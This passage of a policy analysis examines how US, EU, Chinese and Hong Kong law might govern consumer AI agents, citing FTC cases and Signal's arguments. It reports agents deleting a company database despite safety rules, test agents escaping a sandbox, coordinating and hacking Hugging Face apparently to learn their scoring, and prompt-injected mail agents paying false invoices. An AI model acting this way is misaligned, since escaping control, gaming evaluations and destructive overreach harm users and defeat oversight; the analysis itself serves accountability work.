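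Brinsa sees no reversal between the two dates, and that seems right. A customer might have misused Rytr's tool, whereas the developers themselves instructed the test agents. But agents do not always follow instructions. Brinsa describes a coding agent that deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026, despite explicit safety rules. The agent had found a password-like token that allowed the deletion, which took about nine seconds.

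Another reason Ferguson's maxim fits the mail agent badly is that the attacker is the one who tells the agent to send off the archive, so the maxim taken literally applies only to him. To hold the maker responsible, the FTC has to argue that the company left its tool open to a stranger's orders. The FTC has made that kind of argument against companies with careless data security for about twenty years.

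### Applying the two tests to the electrician's email

Under the test Ferguson sets out, to prove deception the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

Deception would be easy to show if the maker had advertised that its agent "always asks before it spends your money" and the agent paid the false invoice without asking. The same is true of a broken promise that the agent never sends mail to strangers or that users can always restore deleted photos. Deception is harder to show when the claims are vaguer, and hardest when the maker promises nothing. OpenClaw's maintainers would be difficult to accuse of deceiving anyone, because they state openly that their assistant can run any command. Such warnings do little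 to protect a maker under European product liability law, but they help a good deal under the deception test. Makers therefore have a reason to be candid under that test, but they don't have to provide a safer default.

Unfairness needs no false claim. Under the statutory test, which the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* applies to Rytr, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

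- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- they cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The lost payment is the easiest injury to prove, because it is a sum of money and the FTC can add up small losses across many users. Deleted photos are less certain to count, since the FTC looks mainly for harm to people's finances, health or safety. For the leaked archive, the best precedent is the FTC's 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory, in which it treated the exposure of sensitive medical information as a substantial injury in itself. An appeals court threw out the order in 2018 without settling that point. The FTC has since dropped its Rytr order, partly because nobody had shown any injury, so it might now want proof that someone had misused the leaked letters.

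The woman could not reasonably have protected herself if the agent came with every permission on and the limits buried in a settings menu. The maker will answer that she could have avoided the harm by leaving payments and deletion switched off, which is probably true if she turned off a working safeguard after a clear warning. In either case, her correspondents could not have changed the agent's settings.

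Weighing the harm against the benefits is much like the calculation in the earlier illustration. Leaving out a safeguard that costs $2 per user and prevents $5 of losses looks unfair, but the FTC must also count lost convenience. If users would pay $4 a year to avoid the safeguard's approval prompts, its total cost is $6, and leaving it out is not unfair. Nobody has good figures of this kind for consumer agents. The FTC must also prove its case, whereas in a European damages claim the controller must show that its security was appropriate.

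The test has a large advantage over the GDPR because it applies to a commercial agent wherever the agent runs. A company that sells a program for a laptop cannot defend itself by saying that it never received the mail. However, non-profits mostly fall outside the FTC's authority. The OpenClaw Foundation probably does too, unless the FTC could show that it operates for the profit of companies such as OpenAI. The woman also cannot sue under the FTC Act herself. She would have to interest the FTC in her case or rely on her state's consumer law, which in many states lets individuals sue.

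### What a first violation costs

A company that breaks the general ban for the first time usually pays no civil penalty. The case typically ends in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated conduct, often for twenty years, and exposes it to fines if it breaks the terms. In January 2025 the FTC set the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation, so if a court counted each of 1,000 affected users as a separate violation, a company that broke its order could owe about $53 million. The FTC can seek penalties for a first offence where a company has broken one of its specific rules, but it has no such rule on the security of agents.

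Refunds are also hard to obtain. For decades the FTC asked federal courts to make companies repay their customers under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which provides for injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the section does not authorise such payments. The FTC can still seek refunds under another section, but for a breach of the general ban it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A lie about payment approvals might meet that test, but a careless default probably would not. In that case, the woman would get her invoice money back only if the maker agreed to refund it in a settlement.

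Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*, a law firm's account of the April 2026 Senate session, records that both FTC commissioners pressed Congress for compensation for victims. Ferguson said he had been asking for it since his confirmation hearing in 2023. So even the leading defender of existing law accepts that its remedies fall short. States can fill part of the gap. California, for example, allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair-competition law, including the first.

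### The Hugging Face break-in and what followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Masnick and Moody recount on the technology blog Techdirt that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had done something similar.

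The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to hacks by AI agents because prosecutors must prove that a person knowingly gained unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to bring a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thought that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. A federal appeals court held in August that a person, never the agent, does the "accessing" under the Act, but this leaves open which person. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, sees a risk that nobody will be legally responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

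Consumer law avoids this difficulty because neither deception nor unfairness requires intent. That helps explain why regulators turned to it so quickly, as the table shows.

| Action | Agents under test | Consumers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general, 3 August | Yes: OpenAI must preserve its records of the break-in | Only as a possible breach of privacy statutes |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, 20 August | Yes | Not the main subject |
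| California's subpoena to OpenAI, 30 September | Yes: a series of incidents | Not the main subject |
| FTC inquiry into several AI developers, disclosed 30 September | Yes | Yes: how companies handle it |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November | Yes | Not the main subject |

Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, traces the states' steps up to October and concedes that much of the wider activity may be "churn". California then went further and sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). A different group of eight states had sued OpenAI in October over what it told the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Those suits use the deception theory but don't involve hacked platforms or leaked mailboxes.

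The FTC's inquiry is the most relevant to household agents. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that a senior official announced on 30 September that the FTC would demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. The article calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The official added that Ferguson had been worried about the companies before the break-in. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and agents' conduct outside their test environments. The FTC reportedly asked for privacy policies too, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

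All this supports Ferguson's claim that officials can act without waiting for a new statute. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within weeks. But none of these actions has produced a ruling, and the ones about test agents may never do much to clarify how the law applies to a product meant to read mail from strangers. Not everyone accepts that existing laws are broad enough, either. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of models, and members of Congress have drafted bills to fill them.

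### Promises, voluntary standards and reputation

The Trump administration shares Ferguson's preference for liability over new rules. On 29 September 2026 the president met the heads of the leading AI companies, who agreed to set up voluntary standards. Zweifel-Keegan says they promised to build good governance and new layers of accountability into how they develop AI. Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, dismissed the agreement, saying that self-regulation by big technology companies has been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

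The commitments are not law, but Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce them. It would do so by suing for deception, as it has long done when companies broke their published privacy policies, on the reasoning that a public promise is a representation to consumers. This works well for a specific promise such as "we delete your mail after thirty days", but less well for a general pledge of good governance made at the White House, because the FTC would have to show that the pledge was likely to mislead ordinary buyers and affect what they bought. Few people choose a mail agent because of such a pledge. Even a successful case would usually end in an order without a fine, and the FTC could not bring one against a developer that never signed the commitments.

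More specific guidance may come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents against threats such as indirect prompt injection, and in February it began an initiative on standards for agents. Any resulting standards would be voluntary, but the FTC could cite them as evidence that a safeguard was known and affordable. States can also reward companies for following a standard. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework such as NIST's.

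Concern for their reputation might give developers some of the incentive that rules would otherwise provide. An agent's user can often cancel at the end of the month, and one widely shared story about a deleted photo library could cost its maker far more than a court would award. Consumer law can strengthen this incentive. If the FTC reliably punishes false claims about security, buyers have more reason to believe the true ones, and a maker that has paid for better safeguards can charge for them. Such enforcement is the best reply to the used-car problem within Ferguson's approach.

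The evidence that reputation gives companies a reason to improve security is mixed. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that companies' share prices fell by about 0.6% when they announced a breach, and that the effect soon became too small to distinguish from chance. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a $600 million loss, which should concern its board, but apparently investors did not expect many customers to leave. OpenClaw spread in early 2026 despite its security flaws, though the bad publicity probably hastened its later improvements. Reputation is the weakest incentive in the case of the leaked archive, because a maker loses no customers over a leak that nobody traces to it.

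### Cases that come late

Critics object that case-by-case enforcement comes after the damage and gives developers little guidance beforehand. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, but the FTC did not sue until 2012 and settled in December 2015. Over a similar period, an email agent would go through hundreds of updates, and its developer might be sold or go out of business.

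Existing law can also give developers little guidance. The appeals court threw out the LabMD order because the FTC had told the company to make its security reasonable without specifying what it had to do. A developer today can't tell from the words "unfair or deceptive" whether it must ask before every payment. Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's remarks in Austin that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied, but Brinsa points out that none of that is law yet.

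Defenders can reply that the law is more predictable than this suggests. When Wyndham complained that it had received no fair warning, another appeals court answered in 2015 that the company could have weighed the costs and benefits of better security and read the FTC's earlier complaints. Since the LabMD ruling, the FTC has written more specific orders. Its published cases, including several against software makers, therefore form a kind of rulebook based on real failures. A committee writing detailed rules for agents in 2024 would have had very little experience to draw on.

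That is a good answer for a company with a legal department. A start-up with three programmers would probably rather have a two-page list of required defaults than a collection of old settlements, so the argument about protecting incumbents also applies to relying on settlements. The FTC can also cancel its orders. It approved the Rytr order in December 2024 and cancelled it a year later, after the agency's leadership had changed but Rytr's conduct had not. By April 2026 only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*. A developer deciding how much to spend on security over the next five years cannot know who will judge its conduct.

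The statute does not require the FTC to wait for victims, because a practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury. A researcher's demonstration that an ordinary email can make an agent empty a mailbox would be evidence that such injury is likely. Ferguson has so far been sceptical of acting before anyone has shown actual harm. If he applies that scepticism to consumer agents, the first case will have to wait until someone notices they have been harmed.

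## The case for limiting what agents may reach

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, wants action before any consumer is harmed. She and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice-president for strategy and global affairs, argue that an agent that can read messages on a phone defeats the messages' encryption, no matter how well its maker builds the agent. They conclude that someone has to limit the access itself.

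### How an agent gets around encryption

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. But the recipient has to see readable text, and an agent with access to her screen or files can read it too, however strong the encryption is. According to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, Whittaker accepts that the mathematics is still sound but says that agents bypass it through their privileged access to the device. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that this access "nullifies our reason for being".

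The prediction she most likes to criticise comes from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who said Copilot could do a family's Christmas shopping by following its group chats. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* lists what she says Copilot would need, including access to her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages, and permission to write to her siblings. She calls this "a kind of a backdoor". That term is a little unfair to the user, who would have asked Copilot to do the shopping, but fairer to the siblings, who chose an encrypted app and never agreed to let Copilot read their messages.

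One example is the phone that ByteDance and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE released in December 2025, with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) cites an industry expert who said that when a task needs planning, the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step, though ByteDance neither stores the images on its servers nor trains on them. If the screen shows an encrypted chat, the uploaded image includes the chat's text.

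Signal's argument is weaker for laptops, where programs have always been less restricted than on phones. But attackers can now do with an injected message what used to require malicious software, and Whittaker expects prompt injection to be the first way they break into encrypted messaging.

In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2025, Tiwari and Whittaker described how building agents into an operating system changes its role. The operating system used to manage the computer's resources fairly neutrally, but with agents built in, it pursues goals under the control of the company that makes it. It can protect an app from other apps, but the app has little protection from the operating system itself.

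The two also warned that agents become less reliable as tasks take more steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step task without error only about 60% of the time. Its mistakes can do more damage if it has more access.

According to Feedbagel's *Signal Leadership Warns of Security and Privacy Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, the main demand of Signal's leaders is that the industry pull back until it has dealt with these threats. They also proposed that agents have no access to an app unless its developer has opted in, that companies stop keeping records of people's digital lives where malware can read them, and that companies explain in detail what their agents can see. Signal has so far had to improvise, using a setting meant to stop people copying films to keep its chats out of Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that regularly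 takes screenshots. That setting can also interfere with screen readers for blind users.

### What the Dutch and Hong Kong authorities asked for

Two privacy regulators reached a similar view of the danger in early 2026, but they mostly addressed users. On 12 February, the Dutch data-protection authority warned about OpenClaw and similar agents. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), it told people and organisations not to use them on systems that hold sensitive data such as access codes, financial records or identity documents. It also told parents to check whether their children had installed one. It advised anyone who kept using an agent to be wary of plug-ins, restrict the agent's access, and replace passwords and keys after a suspected leak.

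The authority added that users remain responsible under the GDPR whether or not the software is open-source. That overstates the law for someone who runs an agent purely for household purposes, because the GDPR exempts such use.

The Dutch authority also asked European lawmakers and regulators to make clear that the AI Act covers such agents, so that authorities can keep unsafe ones off the market. This would achieve less than it seems to, because a household mail agent would still fall outside the Act's security requirements for high-risk systems. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems that are neither high-risk nor subject to its bans or transparency rules. The authority would need lawmakers to change the Act as well as clarify it.

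In its 16 March alert, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026) noted that agents usually start with more access than chatbots and might delete all of a user's email by mistake. It advised users to grant only the access a task needs, never to give an agent administrator rights, to download the latest official version, to run the agent separately from their main system and to keep the final say over risky operations. The alert made no recommendations to developers or lawmakers. The government was stricter about its own computers. It told its bureaus not to install OpenClaw on any computer linked to the government network, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026).

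In August the PCPD published longer guidance advising organisations to choose agents with privacy built into their design and defaults, and to check that the supplier has done this. The guidance puts some indirect pressure on developers, because a company that follows it will turn some products down. The PCPD gave households a checklist that includes backing up important data and removing unused skills.

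This advice is sensible, and anyone running OpenClaw should probably take it. But it doesn't change the developer's costs, so the $2 safeguard still saves the developer only 50 cents. A commercial developer may lose some customers after a warning, though that matters less to a project that gives its software away. The advice also shifts the work to the people least able to do it. If a million users each spend an hour isolating their agents, they spend a million hours on something the developer could do once by switching the sandbox on. A developer might even cite the advice in court to argue that a user who ignored it was partly to blame.

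### What China has advised and what it requires

Chinese bodies have published a great deal on agents, most of it advice. On 10 March 2026 the national cyber emergency centre warned about OpenClaw's weak default settings and the danger of giving it excessive privileges, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). A day later a vulnerability database under the industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes these as recommendations to users, including least privilege and strict limits on exposure to the internet. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, also advises companies to keep the agent away from critical systems, and advises programmers to deny it administrator rights and approve important operations themselves. Huanqiu also carried separate advice that industrial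 firms should, in principle, not give OpenClaw system-level permissions.

Later that month, the emergency centre and a security association addressed new recommendations to developers and cloud providers as well as users, according to Cui (2026) in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. In May, the internet regulator and two other departments issued a national policy on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In Sinocism's translation, the policy treats safety as a "bottom-line" requirement and calls for tools to detect and block an agent's non-compliant behaviour. It supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, but does not list household mail among them.

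In July the standards committee TC260 published security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). Later that month it published two drafts aimed at suppliers, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact with other systems (USITO, 2026). Internet companies also signed a self-regulatory pact on agents and personal data (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

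Accessibility permissions on phones let software read the screen and tap on the user's behalf, so that people with disabilities can use a phone hands-free. They also let an agent use apps whose makers never agreed to give it access. Sacks describes a Chinese think tank's study of six phones with agents, which found that the agents used these permissions to read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and to act without notifying the user. Some phones left the permission on after the agent hailed a taxi, while others switched it off when the task was done.

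The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) sets the most specific limits on such agents. An agent should request only the permissions its task needs, under the phone's existing permission system. It should not make payments for the user or delete data irreversibly, including by emptying the recycle bin. When it operates another app to send email, it should show a notice and let the user stop it at any time. In the case of the electrician's invoice, these rules would prevent the payment and protect the photos. Only the notice would protect the archive, and the woman might not see it in time.

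This standard is voluntary, however, as are most of the Chinese measures:

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and tips on OpenClaw, March 2026 | Mainly users; one set also covers developers and cloud providers | Advice |
| National policy on agents, May 2026 | Government and industry | Sets direction; no specific duty for a mail agent |
| TC260 guidelines, July 2026 | Organisations that deploy or use agents | Recommended practice |
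| TC260 drafts, July 2026 | Providers of AI browsers, agents and tools | Drafts of recommended practice |
| Software association's standard, October 2025 | Designers, developers and operators of agents | Voluntary |
| Industry pact, July 2026 | Companies that signed it | A promise |
| Network-access approval | Phone makers | Compulsory |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Those who handle personal data, except for household purposes | Compulsory, with fines |

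The data law, in force since 2021, resembles the GDPR and allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. It limits handlers to the data they need, but it has the same gap for an agent that runs wholly on its owner's computer. The approval requirement gives the government direct power over phone makers, who need approval to sell an agent phone. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reports that four agent phones were approved on 29 September, after a Doubao phone became the first in late August. However, approval is not evidence that anyone tested the agent with a malicious email.

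### Who could enforce a limit

The maker of the operating system is in the best position to limit what agents may reach. On the Doubao phone, the agent taps the screen through an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which an ordinary downloaded app cannot obtain and the phone's manufacturer has to grant. If manufacturers refused, such an agent would have to use the interfaces that apps offer or accessibility permissions, which the operating system also controls.

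But these companies want to sell agents, so they have little commercial reason to give Signal a switch that keeps their own agents out. Microsoft is building Project Solara, a system in which agents replace apps as the main way of using a device, and The Next Web reports that Google and Apple have similar plans.

App makers have reason to limit what agents can reach, but they often lack the means to do it. Banks in China found that they could not tell the Doubao agent's taps from a customer's. Many large apps still blocked the agent within days of the release of the first phone that carried it. WeChat, which most people in China need for messages and payments, said the phone had triggered its security controls.

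ByteDance then adopted a new protocol that lets developers specify whether the assistant may operate their apps, down to the page and type of action. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 151 apps had refused by mid-October and that ByteDance promised to respect their refusals. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concludes that most apps do not yet allow agents access.

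This is close to what Signal asks for, and it suggests that refusing access can change a product. A phone that cannot operate WeChat loses much of its appeal in China, so ByteDance had a commercial reason to negotiate, which warnings to users had not given it. But the default is the opposite of Signal's. The assistant may gradually expand into any app whose developer has not refused, so a small developer who never hears of the protocol has in effect agreed. ByteDance could also withdraw the protocol, since no law requires it to offer one.

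Lawmakers could require operating systems to include such a switch, off by default, and to enforce it. Compliance would be much easier to check than resistance to prompt injection. An inspector would mark an app as closed, ask the agent to read it and see whether it could. There are also only a few operating systems to inspect. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require them to have secure defaults and to minimise the data they process, but it does not expressly give an app's developer the right to shut an agent out. A switch in the operating system would also restrict OpenClaw less on a laptop, where the owner can usually give a program free access to her files.

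### Whether limits would leave anything useful

An agent can't sort a user's mail without opening it. A strict limit on access could therefore make agents safe mainly by making them useless, and users who wanted the convenience would look for ways around it.

Signal's proposal doesn't require that, because agents can be given partial access. Samsung's Galaxy S26 mostly works through interfaces that app makers have opened to it, though Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads and taps the screen. A calendar app could tell an agent which evenings are free without showing it the rest of the calendar. Meta says its assistant can read only the WhatsApp messages that someone sends to it, so a user can share one message and keep the others private.

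An off switch would help the woman with the mail agent less than one would expect from Whittaker's argument. She wants the agent to read mail, organise photos and pay bills, so she would turn on access for all three, and the false invoice would still work. The switch would protect data her agent doesn't need, such as her Signal chats. To protect the rest, she needs finer limits like the Chinese association's, under which an agent may move photos but not erase them. Asking her to approve every action would be a poor substitute, because she would soon stop reading the prompts.

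### Whether limits would shut out rivals

The more serious objection is that a company can use security as an excuse to exclude a competitor. The Doubao list gives grounds for suspicion. Three-quarters of the 151 apps that refused belong to four groups that compete with ByteDance: Tencent (65), Alibaba (23), Kuaishou (14) and Meituan (11). Competing AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi refused too. Sang Jitao, a professor in Beijing, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". But the list also includes large banks and all three national telecom companies, which have less reason to fear competition from ByteDance. The list doesn't include the companies' reasons for refusing, and many probably had both security and competitive motives.

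The American dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops for its users, raises the same issue. It began in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, finding Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon,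 Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

The ruling is preliminary and concerns hacking law, so it does not stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means. But its reasoning is a problem for Signal, because if an agent's visit counts as the user's own, users may presumably let software read their messages for them. The Chinese software association also takes this side in its standard, under which apps should not demand authorisation beyond the user's. Signal's best reply is that a shopping basket concerns mainly the shopper and the shop, while a conversation also belongs to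 the other people in it. The user cannot consent for them, and only the app is in a position to speak for them.

EU law deals with exclusion more directly. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Apple's iOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows, to let other companies use the same operating system features as the platform's own services, free of charge. If Google lets its own agent read the screen across all apps, a rival may be able to demand the same access, which could increase the number of agents that can read a private chat. The Act allows platforms to take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but they must justify those measures and show that they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

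The duty requires equal treatment, however, so it still allows a limit that applies to every agent. A platform that kept all agents out of Signal, including its own, would not be giving itself an advantage. The Act already does something similar for messaging, requiring the largest services to open up to smaller ones while preserving end-to-end encryption. Regulators could apply the same test to app makers. If WeChat blocked Doubao for security reasons but gave Tencent's own assistant the same access, it would have to justify the difference.

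## What regulators have required of software with broad local access

Programs with access to almost everything on a person's computer existed before AI agents. Between 2007 and 2024, the FTC settled with six companies that had distributed software with unusually broad access: Sony BMG, Sears, Lenovo, Zoom, SpyFone and Avast. These settlements are good evidence of what a regulator can obtain from software makers under a general consumer law. No court tested the allegations, so the facts of each case come mostly from the FTC.

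In the earliest cases, the FTC mainly wanted companies to tell users what their software did. By 2020, it was telling a company how to check updates before releasing them. The later orders are more relevant to agents, whose users already know the software is there.

### Sony BMG and Sears: tell users and ask first

Sony BMG sold about 17 million music CDs, across more than 100 titles, that carried copy-protection software. People had to install the software to play the CDs on a Windows computer. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2007), one version, XCP, hid itself from Windows in a way that let malicious programs hide from security software too. Another version, MediaMax 5.0, let someone with a limited account take full control of the computer. Parts of MediaMax stayed on the computer even if the owner refused the licence. An owner who deleted XCP by hand could lose the use of the CD drive.

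The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) required Sony BMG to describe the software on the packaging, ask before installing it, stop hiding it, and provide a way to remove it. Sony BMG also had to offer a free removal program and a security patch for two years, and pay up to $150 towards repairs if a customer had damaged a computer while trying to remove XCP. The FTC imposed no fine. According to Digital Trends' *Sony BMG Settles DRM Case with FTC*, the company had recently agreed to pay $4.25 million in a separate settlement, which works out to about 25 cents per CD.

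The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, had wanted the FTC to go further and require Sony BMG to test all its software for security problems before release and send the FTC the results. The FTC (2007) replied that such testing was good business practice but refused to require it, because the complaint concerned secret installation and hidden files, not a failure to test.

In the FTC's announcement, its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, explained the principle behind the case: "Consumers' computers belong to them". But the same principle also lets an owner give an agent full access to her computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) called disclosure "not much of a remedy" even for CDs, since fans who wanted the music would have to accept whatever came with it.

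Sears told users what its tracking software collected, but in a place where few would read it. In 2007 the retailer began inviting visitors to its websites to join an online "community". It paid $10 to people who kept a "research" program on their computers for at least a month, and told them the program would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2009), the program also transmitted the text of secure pages, including bank statements, prescription records and library loans, and could show who had emailed whom and about what. Sears described this tracking in a licence agreement displayed ten lines at a time, starting at about line 75.

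The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2009) gave Sears three days to stop collecting data through the program and five days to destroy what it had collected. Sears also had to tell users how to remove the program and offer help by phone and email. Before distributing any new tracking software, it had to list the data the software would collect on a separate screen and get consent through a button that was not already selected. The order did not require Sears to pay any money and contained no security requirements.

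In February 2018 the FTC relaxed the order at Sears's request. The consent rule had applied even to a shopping app that remembered what was in a customer's basket. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* called the rule "burdensome and counterproductive" for data collection that customers expect. The rule no longer covers information about how someone uses the program itself. The change is sensible for shopping apps, but it suggests that a consent rule would demand little from the maker of a mail agent. Someone who asks an agent to sort her mail expects it to read the mail. The maker would need special consent to record her browsing for advertisers, but the rule would not make the agent better at resisting a stranger's instructions.

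### Lenovo and Zoom: check the software

In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with a preinstalled advertising program from Superfish. If a shopper moved the cursor over a picture of an owl pendant, the program showed advertisements for similar pendants. To work on encrypted websites too, it placed itself between the browser and every site the owner visited, decrypting and re-encrypting the traffic. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Lenovo, this let the program see passwords, medical information and web-based email, although it sent Superfish much less than that.

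The program also weakened the browser's protection. Browsers check a website's digital certificate to make sure the site is genuine. Superfish's program replaced these certificates with its own without adequately checking the originals, so owners might get no warning about a fake site. It also used the same encryption key on every laptop, protected by the same password, "komodia", which researchers cracked in less than an hour. An attacker who had cracked the password on one laptop could target all the others.

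More than 750,000 Americans bought a laptop with the program, and over half of them got the flawed original version. In September 2014, a researcher told Lenovo about problems with the program. Lenovo began installing a safer version that December, but until researchers published the flaws in February 2015, it kept shipping laptops with the old version and did not update them. The FTC alleged that Lenovo could have found the flaws beforehand through "readily available and relatively low-cost security measures", which makes this the closest of the six cases to the $2 safeguard.

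The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017) still required consent for this kind of advertising software, and an effective way to remove it. But it also required Lenovo to run a security programme for most of the consumer software it preinstalls, and to have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. The law firm WSGR concluded that the FTC believes hardware makers must evaluate the security of other companies' software before preinstalling it. A phone maker that ships another company's agent would be in much the same position.

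The FTC (2017) announced the settlement jointly with 32 state attorneys general. Lenovo paid the states $3.5 million, less than $5 per laptop, and later paid $7.3 million to settle a class action by buyers. The two payments came to about $14 per laptop.

Zoom's case is closer to that of an AI agent because the company bypassed an approval prompt. In 2018 Apple changed its Safari browser to ask users before a link could open another program. Zoom responded that July with a Mac update that secretly installed a small web server, a program that answers requests from web pages. Zoom's notes on the update mentioned only "Minor bug fixes". The server opened Zoom without Safari's prompt and, under Zoom's default settings, the meeting switched on the user's camera. A stranger could therefore watch someone through their webcam after getting them to click one malicious link. The server also stayed on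 the computer after the user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall it.

In its *Complaint* against Zoom, the FTC said more than 3.8 million Americans were affected. It also accused Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption while keeping the keys to most customers' meetings on its own servers.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Zoom is much more specific than the earlier orders. It requires testing very similar to what the FTC had refused to require of Sony BMG thirteen years earlier. Before each new version of the meeting software is released, security staff must review it for commonly known vulnerabilities and determine whether it bypasses a security feature of the browser or operating system. If it does, Zoom may release it only if the bypass creates no material risk or the company adds other protection to offset the risk. Zoom must fix serious vulnerabilities in its systems within 30 days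 or record why it has not. Outside assessors check these measures every two years and may not rely mainly on what Zoom's managers tell them.

Zoom paid no money under the FTC settlement. Slaughter (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, objected that customers would not get refunds or even a notice that Zoom's security claims had been false, which weakened the case as a deterrent. She also thought the order missed the main problem, Zoom's readiness to put ease of use before privacy. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. In 2021, Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a private class action over its encryption claims and other privacy and security complaints.

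The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that the FTC had not alleged any tangible harm, such as a data breach. The case is therefore a useful precedent for acting on a researcher's demonstration before anyone loses an archive, but today's FTC is less likely to follow it because Ferguson is sceptical of such cases.

### SpyFone and Avast: stop the business

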